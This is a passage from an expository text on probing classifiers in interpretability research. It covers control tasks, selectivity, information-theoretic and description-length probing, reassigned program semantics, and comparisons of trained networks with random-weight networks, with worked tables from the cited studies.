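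Hewitt and Liang also looked for ways to limit a probe's capacity without losing accuracy on the real task. Shrinking the probe worked best. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the part-of-speech probe's real accuracy by 0.1 points and its control accuracy by 12.2 points. Limiting the rank of the linear probe, so that its predictions depend on only 10 weighted sums, had a similar but smaller effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, but only at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, because real tags follow general rules that a probe can learn from few examples, while random tags do not. On dependencies, it also lowered accuracy on the real task.

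Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It did little to improve the selectivity of the nonlinear probes and sometimes lowered it, although it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech. Both methods are commonly used to reduce overfitting, meaning a gap between training and test accuracy. But a probe can memorise the tag of each word type without showing this gap, because the same words appear in the test set.

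The probes' errors illustrate what extra capacity can do. The Treebank has separate tags for singular and plural proper nouns. The nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, although it is part of a singular name. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and combined them itself. If so, it computed a category that the network may not have represented. But the nonlinear probe was also better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment", and it is hard to know whether that ability came from ELMo or from the probe.

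### How selectivity reversed the ranking of two layers

Earlier studies had found that probes on ELMo's first contextual layer tagged parts of speech slightly better than probes on the second, and it was natural to conclude that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang confirmed the difference in accuracy but found the opposite difference in selectivity. The control accuracies in this table follow from the other two columns:

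| Linear probe on | Real tags | Control tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On the real tags, a probe on the second layer scores 0.6 points lower than one on the first layer, but on the random tags it scores 6.0 points lower. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so the first layer's small advantage on the real tags may come from that rather than from a better representation of grammar.

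Hewitt and Liang also tested a baseline in which untrained layers replaced the contextual ones. A linear probe still scored 96.3% there, almost as high as on the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. This suggests that the probe relied more on word identity with the untrained layers.

The reversal did not occur for dependencies. The bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, and its accuracy was also higher on the first, by more than five points. For parts of speech, the result shows that a difference of 0.6 points in accuracy is too small to rank two layers that differ so much in how easily a probe can identify words, but it does not establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

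### Is there a difference between learning the task and finding the information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that Hewitt and Liang posed a false choice. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate I(T; h), the mutual information between the tag T and the activation h. As in Harding's test of the Information criterion, a probe's loss sets a lower bound on it:

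I(T; h) ≥ H(T) − loss

where H(T) is again the uncertainty about the tag alone. A better probe has a lower loss and brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. A deliberately weakened probe gives a worse estimate. On this view, there is nothing to separate, because a probe can only learn to predict the tags from an activation if the activation carries the information.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. A lookup table with no trained weights solves it almost perfectly by returning the tag recorded for each word, or the most common tag if the word is unknown. The task removes all ambiguity, so a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of how people learn a language.

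Their alternative leaves the labels alone and changes the activation. A control function c replaces each activation with something that contains less, such as a fixed vector for the word type, which removes the influence of the context. The gain is the difference in information:

gain = I(T; h) − I(T; c(h))

Processing h cannot add information about T. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, and it means the true gain is never negative.

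Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information about a word's grammatical role a multilingual version of BERT provides than fastText word vectors, which served as the control, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing BERT's activation reduced it to 0.23 bits, while knowing only the fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits. BERT's use of context therefore gained 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true value cannot be negative, so this result must reflect the limits of probes trained on finite data. On dependency labels, where context matters more, BERT always provided more information than the word vectors, but the gain was at most 12% of the total.

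The same inequality leads to the more drastic conclusion that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but none about the network. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, which is very plausible for vectors of real numbers. Someone with unlimited skill could then reconstruct the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

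This result is correct, but it undermines the advice to use the best possible probe, because there is no point in estimating the total information more accurately if it is already known. Pimentel and colleagues themselves urge researchers to study ease of extraction instead, but they don't propose a way to measure it. Hewitt and Liang's use of small probes is a crude attempt to do so.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction within the same framework. They write the probe's loss as

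loss = H(T) − I(T; h) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best predictions anyone could make from h. The loss can fall because the activation carries more information or because the probe gets closer to the best predictions. KL is never negative, so a very low loss still requires an informative activation. But when two probes or two layers differ slightly in their losses, either term could be responsible, and that is the situation in most layer comparisons.

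Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because each label is a fixed function of the word and the activation reveals the word. The empirical support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, and the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this strong agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gives equally low correlations. It seems more natural to conclude that none of these criteria reliably identifies the best probe.

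### Control accuracy also depends on the network

A different problem emerged from a study of prompting. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, did not train a separate classifier. They trained a short sequence of artificial input vectors, called a prefix, that makes the language model GPT-2 itself output the label. They compared this method with a linear and a nonlinear probe, using real and random part-of-speech tags, first on the trained GPT-2 and then on a copy with random weights:

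| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random weights: real | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Results on the random network suggest that, of the three methods, prompting learns the least on its own. It performs hardly better there than always choosing the most common tag, while the two probes still do considerably better. Hewitt and Liang's criterion gives the opposite ranking. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, about 20 points, which by their criterion makes it the method most likely to have learned the task on its own.

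Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by rejecting an assumption behind control tasks, that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, it would be the same for both networks, but the linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% and prompting's fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Memorising a tag for each word requires recognising the word, and some activations make this much easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's explanation for the two ELMo layers depends on the same fact.

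Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing ordinary probes on the same activations, where differences in control accuracy can only come from the probe. Between layers or networks, a difference in selectivity reflects both how well a probe can read the property and how well it can read word identity. Such a difference can still be informative, as it was for ELMo, but low selectivity may only mean that the network encodes word identity.

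### Measuring effort in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how easily a probe can extract a property. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. A label the probe predicts correctly with high confidence takes almost no bits, and one it gives a probability of one half takes one bit.

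Bob also needs the probe, and a large probe that memorised everything would take many bits to send. The online code avoids sending the probe directly. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. After each block, they retrain on everything sent so far, until Bob has all the labels.

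Suppose there are 800 words, each a noun or a verb, and Alice sends them in four blocks. In the table, the probabilities are invented, and each one is what the latest probe gives to the correct label:

| Labels sent | Real: probability | Real: bits | Random: probability | Random: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
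| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 192 | | 476 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Suppose that, after training on all 800 words, both probes label 95% of the words in new sentences correctly. The random labels still took about two and a half times as many bits as the other labels, because their probe needed far more examples before its predictions became useful. The description length adds up performance over the whole course of learning, so it is shorter when a probe can learn the rule quickly.

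Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo, with the same data as Hewitt and Liang and a large probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 consists of the fixed word vectors, and the code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

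At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a word's vector fully determines its random tag but not the part of speech of an ambiguous word. The random tags still needed nearly twice as many bits to encode, so code length separates the two tasks.

A second method, the variational code, explicitly counts the code needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that add more to the total code length than they save. It gave similar results. In a post about the work, Voita (2020) reports that the probes for real tags shrank to between 33 and 75 units in their second and third layers, while the probes for random tags stayed dense. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable probe size by hand, but this method determines it during training. Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% for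 layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% for layer 1 and 97.48% for layer 2. The code lengths always ranked the layers in the same order.

Selectivity gives a different order. The real tags have a shorter code on layer 1 than on layer 2, which agrees with plain accuracy. This is because description length measures how hard the tags are to predict by any means, including recognising the word. The random tags also have a shorter code on layer 1, which confirms that words are easier to recognise there. Description length therefore provides the measure of ease that Pimentel and colleagues called for, but it doesn't show whether the probe predicts the tags from grammar or from the word itself.

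### Reassigning the meaning of a robot's commands

Random tags work as a control when memorisation is the main worry, but they are less useful when a probe might compute the property from other information in the activation. Jin and Rinard faced this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), where they asked whether a language model learns what programs do or only what they look like.

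Jin and Rinard's programs are written in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. They use five commands: move one space forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick up a marker. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each command leads to exactly one new state of the grid.

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. They ran each program on five random 8-by-8 grids and wrote out the grids before and after the run, followed by the program. They then trained a transformer with 350 million weights from scratch to predict the next token of these texts. At the end of training, they gave it pairs of grids it had not seen and had it write programs. 92.4% of its programs turned every starting grid into the correct final grid.

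The training text never showed the states between the first and the last. To test whether the model tracked them anyway, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations as it wrote each program and averaged them over the layers. They also ran the unfinished program on the starting grids to get the robot's current state. Probes then predicted three features of that state from the averaged activations: the direction the robot faced, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

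A linear probe scored 63.2%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score rose almost in step with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.90). These results suggest that the model had learned to trace the robot's path, but they don't prove it.

Another explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record, is that the activations contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. A probe trained on thousands of examples with the correct states could then learn what the commands mean and run the program itself. An ordinary control task, which assigns random features to each state, would not detect this. No probe could compute random features by running the program, so a low control score would be compatible with either explanation.

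Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and the activations but changed what the commands mean:

| Command | Original meaning | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up marker | pick up marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down marker | put down marker | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
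| move | move | move | turn left |

Suppose the robot starts at position (0, 0), faces north and has no obstacles nearby. For the program turnRight, move, turnLeft, move, the three sets of meanings give these states:

| After | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| move | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| turnLeft | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
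| move | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

For each new set of meanings, Jin and Rinard trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations held only a record of the commands, the new probe could learn the new meanings just as the first probe learned the original ones, because both sets consist of the same kinds of actions and the programs combine them in the same way. The two probes should then score about equally. If the activations hold the robot's state under the original meanings, only the original probe can read its answer directly. The new probe has to convert that state into the new one or reconstruct the path from whatever record of the commands exists, so its score should drop.

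The scores for the current state, in percent, were as follows:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse when the meanings were reassigned, and the gaps generally widened as the model got better at writing programs. Jin and Rinard conclude that the probe's own learning cannot explain its whole score, which is evidence against the idea that the model stores only a syntactic record.

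The table also shows that the probe with two hidden layers reached 76.1% on the adversarial states, whose meanings the model never encountered. Some of this probably comes from guessing common answers, and the rest must come from the probe's own computation. Only about 6 points of the original 82.3% are clearly beyond what the probe could manage for an arbitrary set of meanings. The gap is about 10 points for the linear probe, but its scores are much lower.

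### Could the reassigned task simply be harder?

A drop in accuracy is evidence against the syntactic-record explanation only if the new meanings are no harder to learn than the old ones. The adversarial meanings are probably harder, because all five commands affect the robot's direction or position, and four of them turn it. Under the original meanings, only two commands turn the robot, and a probe that runs the program can ignore the two marker commands because they change neither direction nor position.

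One of Jin and Rinard's additional experiments fits this suspicion. They broke down the linear probe's adversarial gap by feature, in a setting where the model could not see the final grids. For states after two commands, the gap was 25 points for direction, the feature that now depends on more commands, but less than 4 for position and 1 for the obstacle. The larger gap could also arise because the model represented direction especially well, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

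The flipped meanings are better matched because they involve the same number of turns and moves, and the robot's path is the mirror image of the original as long as no obstacle gets in the way. But a probe that can read the original state and the starting direction can get the flipped state just by reflecting the path. Even if the model tracked the robot perfectly, a probe with hidden layers might therefore do almost as well on the flipped states as on the original ones. The largest probe's gap of 1.7 points is what one would expect in that case, but it would also fit a model that tracked the robot only slightly.

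So neither comparison is both very fair and very sensitive, but the changes in the gaps during training provide some extra evidence. Both gaps were near zero in the middle of training, when the model's programs had already become varied, and grew later as more of the programs became correct. A fixed difference in difficulty would have produced gaps from the beginning. But the programs kept changing, and Jin and Rinard note that some mixtures of programs may be easier under one set of meanings than another. Early in training, the adversarial gap was often negative.

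The final grids in the prompt are another possible source of the gap. They show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so they could help a probe with the original states but offer less help with the reassigned ones. When Jin and Rinard replaced these grids with empty ones and made the model read the reference program, the scores changed as follows:

| Probe, final grids hidden | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
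|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54.6 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 63.8 | 63.7 | 51.3 |

The flipped gap almost disappears, while the adversarial gap remains. Jin and Rinard stress that the model never saw such inputs in training, and that the flipped meanings are a demanding baseline because of the mirror symmetry. They take the remaining adversarial gap as strong support for their view, but the difference in difficulty makes it weaker support than they suggest.

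The study shows that the model probably learned something about what the commands do. By the end of training, the original states were easier to read from its activations than two alternatives were, and this advantage developed as the model learned to write correct programs. But the scores don't show how much of the robot's path the model computes at each step, because a probe with two hidden layers can compute much of the path itself.

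### Controls matched to position in a chain of thought

Later researchers have adapted control tasks to the shortcut that seems most likely in their data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. They wanted to know which activations along the chain contain what the model needs to solve the problem.

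They labelled the activations by experiment. For each token of the chain, they copied the activation at one layer into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. The copy replaced the activation at the last position of the prompt. If the model then answered correctly, they called the copied activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average, 17% of the activations from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were recovering.

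Mehrafarin and Konstas then trained a separate linear probe for each of 25 reasoning tasks to predict this label from the activation alone. They split the data by question, so that activations from the same chain never appeared in both the training and test sets. The average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

Activations early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating an activation's position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate for that position. Random labels for each word type would not test for this, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls based on position.

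The origin control assigns each position one random label, shared by all activations at that position across questions. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and a probe can solve it only by identifying the position. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. If 30 of 100 activations at the tenth token are labeled "recovering", a random 30 carry that label after the shuffle. A probe can then predict only the share of "recovering" labels at each position.

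| Average AUROC | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The within-position control is the more direct test because it contains exactly the advantage that position gives in the real data, which turns out to be small. Selectivity against this control, measured as the probe's AUROC minus the control's, averaged 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen and was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. The weakest case was a causal judgement task on Qwen, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.524. Its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control, so there is little reason to think this probe read anything.

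For the other tasks, position cannot explain the scores, but shuffling the labels across questions also removes any link between a label and its question. Easier questions are likely to have more recovering activations. A probe that detected easy questions would therefore do well on the real labels and fail on both controls, just like a probe that detected useful steps in the reasoning. One could distinguish the two by shuffling the labels within each chain, among activations at similar positions, so that each question keeps its own success rate.

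## Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

Researchers can also test a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, keeping the labels that a control task would change. If the probe reads a property just as well from this copy, its score on the trained network is no evidence that the network learned the property in training.

### Why random weights preserve the input

Random weights scramble the input but destroy very little of it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token. The proof relies on activations being a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. This implies that two prompts have equal activations either for every setting of the weights or for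 a vanishingly small share of settings. The first case is impossible because, for any two different prompts, some setting of the weights gives them different activations, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activations, and this remains true after training by gradient descent.

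The proof does not show that the information is easy to read, but random layers often make it easier to read too. In the toy problem, a linear probe could not tell whether two entries u and v were equal. If the entries first pass through 50 ReLU units with random weights, some units will happen to respond more strongly when the entries agree and others when they differ, and a linear probe can combine them into the right answer. Alain and Bengio observed this effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, whose layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2% before any training.

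A linear probe on enough random units can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated this with data generated from two hidden numbers. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, whether the weights were trained or random.

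Training can even remove information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. In 10 of 13 image classifiers, layers with random weights preserved slightly more of their input on average than trained layers.

### Ranking the trained network among random ones

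To test whether training matters, researchers keep the architecture, the data and the type of probe the same. They draw new random weights B times, train a probe on each random network, and see where the trained network's score falls among the results. The p-value estimates how often a random network would score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

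Suppose a probe scores 0.84 on the trained network and between 0.71 and 0.79 on 19 random ones. Then p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one of the random networks had scored 0.85, p would be 2/20 = 0.10.

The added ones count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be just another draw, and its chance of ranking first among all B + 1 networks would be 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest possible p-value, about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Without the added ones, p could be zero, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) rejects as meaningless for a test based on random draws.

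Because the p-value depends only on rank, researchers also need to report the size of the gap. One common measure, Z, is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. If those scores average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the gap in the example is 0.09 and Z is 4.5.

The comparison is fair only if the probe is tuned for each network. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3, an image model, to predict the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With a fixed penalty on large probe weights, R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained one. The untrained activations varied less, so the probe needed larger weights, which the penalty limited. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation doubled the untrained model's R² to 0.66.

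### The dead salmon and multiple comparisons

A famous warning about false positives comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal for each of 8,064 small volumes called voxels. The signal differed between photographs and rest in 16 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these were in the salmon's brain cavity.

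At that threshold, about eight of 8,064 voxels should pass by chance alone. One kind of correction limits the probability of even a single false positive across all the tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A less strict kind limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. Bennett and colleagues applied a correction of each kind, and no voxels remained, even when they relaxed the limit to 0.25.

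Probing every layer raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test 12 layers at a threshold of 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0042, and p can be that low only with at least 239 random networks. Researchers can use fewer random networks if they instead compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network.

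In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues describe a related error that these corrections do not fix. If researchers select the voxels with the highest correlations and then report those correlations, the numbers will be inflated, because the selection favours voxels where noise happened to raise the correlation. The same happens when researchers choose a layer by its test score and then report that score.

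### Random BERT on film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment on a neural network. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averages the activations over each sentence. At various layers, some of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. A simple probe also scored above chance.

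The paper treats chance findings as the easy case, because correcting for multiple comparisons removes them. Correction doesn't help when an effect is far too large to be luck but also occurs in networks with random weights. For example, a BERT model with random weights still assigns each word its own vector, so the average vector for a review depends on which words the review contains. A probe can then learn that "terrible" predicts a negative review.

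The appendix therefore compares trained networks with 100 random ones on three tasks:

| Property | Trained network | Against a simple baseline | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 review sentences | BERT | All layers far above guessing | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Large effects over the most common tag | Only the middle layers above |
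| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Word vectors alone far above guessing | Final layers above |

In the third experiment, the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them had random weights. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The final layers had a Z of about 25, but even a small gap gives a large Z when the random networks score almost the same as one another.

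### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes. The examples here apply them to the noun-or-verb probe:

| Failure mode | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance | Researchers test 12 layers and report the one that passes | Repeated runs, correction for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | The network stores the category in a form no linear probe can read | Report how large the remaining error is |
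| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Part of speech and word frequency predict the labels equally well | Allow fewer explanations or run more informative tests |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers cite decodability as evidence that the network computes the category | Null models |

The random BERT case involved both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more data of the same kind cannot solve it. Its example is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The explanations "the output follows A" and "the output follows B" both predict every output correctly. To find out that both units matter, researchers have to set each one to 1 while X is 0, and comparing the network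 with a random one would not help.

### A chemistry network that scored no better after training

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) report a probe result that did not depend on training in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*. A GFlowNet is a network that builds objects step by step and learns to produce high-reward objects more often. They studied SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that builds molecules from purchasable ingredients using known chemical reactions. Its reward was a standard score for drug-likeness.

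They trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the network's activations for 32,054 molecules. The probes reached an R² of 0.996 for a molecule's size and 0.59 for drug-likeness, and a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for halogen atoms. The scores hardly changed when the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. The probes fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, but any probe would, so this check is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task.

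A S and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. For every property, the R² from the untrained network was within 0.036 of the R² from the trained one. For drug-likeness, it was 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained, and for size and weight the untrained network did slightly better. The input already describes the atoms and their surroundings in detail, and all eleven properties follow from the molecule's structure, so random layers preserve enough information for the probes to predict them.

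The study used only one random network (B = 1), so the smallest possible p-value was 0.5 and the design could never have shown that training helped. This is less of a problem for the study's conclusion that the gap between trained and untrained scores is negligible, but more random networks would show how much the untrained scores vary.

### Relations that only the trained network makes readable

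The outcome was very different for a task that requires combining several sentences. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Other descriptions were about family trees, metro maps, the order of variables and social interactions. The sentences came in random order, and each text ended with a list of all the objects or people in a fixed order. The probe read the activations at the words in this final list, so the distance between two words in the text could not reveal whether they were related.

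Their polar probe applies the same linear map B to the activations h₁ and h₂ of two words and looks at the difference:

δ = B(h₁ − h₂)

The length of δ should reflect how many relations separate the two things, so directly related things should lie close together. Its direction should indicate the type of relation, such as "left of" or "below". The probe learns B and one typical direction per relation type from 30 structures, each described in 20 ways. The test uses 50 new structures.

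Diego-Simón and colleagues scored the results by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the middle layers of the trained Llama3-8B, the correlation peaked at about 0.80 for the distances and between 0.50 and 0.70 for the types. In a randomly initialised copy, both correlations were near zero at every layer.

The study also tested whether larger activations alone could explain the result. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, larger trained models scored higher, but random models stayed near chance at every size. Scores also rose gradually across nine checkpoints of OLMo-7B saved during training.

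The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that the random model's activations also differ from one description to another, so they probably do contain the relations, but not in a form this probe can read. Training made the difference here because the word "ball" doesn't indicate where the ball is, and the model has to gather that information from other parts of the text. In the chemistry study, the input already held most of the information in a form the probe could read.

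### Choosing the null model

A network with entirely random weights differs from the trained one in many ways at once. Other null models keep part of what the network learned, which makes the comparison more specific:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture | Did training make the property easier to read? |
| Random layers above trained word vectors | Word vectors | Did the later layers add anything? |
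| One block random | All other trained weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual entries? |
| Early checkpoint | Initial weights and some training | When did the property become readable? |

Voita and Titov used the second design on ELMo, keeping its word vectors and replacing all the weights above them with random matrices. They note that probes are surprisingly accurate on random models, but they found that description length still differed greatly between the trained and random versions.

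Re-initialising one block is harder to interpret. The layers after it receive inputs unlike those in training, so a lower score at a later layer may come from general damage rather than the loss of something specific that the block computed. Random rotation cannot test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same score. It is a better test of claims about single entries, such as "unit 212 detects verbs".

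A network may already have learned the property by an early checkpoint. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, probes were almost perfect at the first trained checkpoint, so anyone who used it as the baseline would have concluded that training contributed almost nothing.

Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random layers. A weight matrix picks out directions in its input and stretches each by a certain amount. Copying the trained directions made the input easier to recover in 11 of 13 networks, while copying the amounts of stretching made it harder in all 13. In the image classifier ResNet50, the trained and random layers differed by only 0.003 in average R², although copying the directions alone raised R² by 0.035 and copying the amounts of stretching lowered it by 0.021. A gap near zero can therefore result from several effects of training that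 cancel out.

### When a random network does equally well

The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues also shows how a probe can miss a large effect of training. With 1,024 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the two hidden numbers almost perfectly from both the trained and the random network, so training could barely raise its score. The researchers then predicted the activations from the two numbers instead. The numbers explained 99% of the variance in the activations for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 78% for one trained without it, and only about 20% for the random network. Training had organised the activations around the two numbers.

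This reverse measure can also mislead. For DINOv3, the positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained model's activations and 2% in an untrained model's, which agrees with the probe scores. On two other image datasets, the probe read the properties better from the trained model, but the properties explained a larger share of the variance in the untrained one. The untrained model's activations varied along only a few directions on those datasets, which made a high share easier to reach.

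The chemistry result also does not imply that drug-likeness is irrelevant to SynFlowNet. The trained network generates molecules with high drug-likeness scores and the untrained one cannot, so training had an effect that the probes did not detect. To find it, researchers would have to study how the network selects its next step.

A probe that does better on a trained network than on every untrained one may still be reading a correlated feature, such as word frequency, because training may have made that feature easier to read too. The comparison also doesn't test whether later layers use the information the probe found.

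## Measuring what the input already gives away

Researchers can measure how well simple input features alone predict the property, to find out how much of a probe's score a correlated feature could explain.

### Neighbouring words as a shortcut

Probes for grammar usually read one word's activation at a time. Such a probe can't compare words, so if it can tell how a word relates to the rest of the sentence, it seems that the network must have worked this out. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, challenged this reasoning. They trained probes with 64 hidden units to name a nearby word from a single activation, choosing among 8,282 words. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

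| Word to predict | ELMo, fixed word vectors | ELMo, first contextual layer | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Two positions away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three positions away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

A probe that can identify the neighbouring words may be able to label a word correctly without any grammar from the network. For example, "run" is a noun after "long" and a verb after "they", and a probe could learn such rules from its labelled examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, meaning that the probe uses only the identity of nearby words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to rule it out, and that the usual controls cannot do so. Hewitt and Liang's random tags do not depend on the neighbours, and fixed word vectors contain little information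 about them. Random layers do mix in information about the neighbours, but trained layers may preserve it better.

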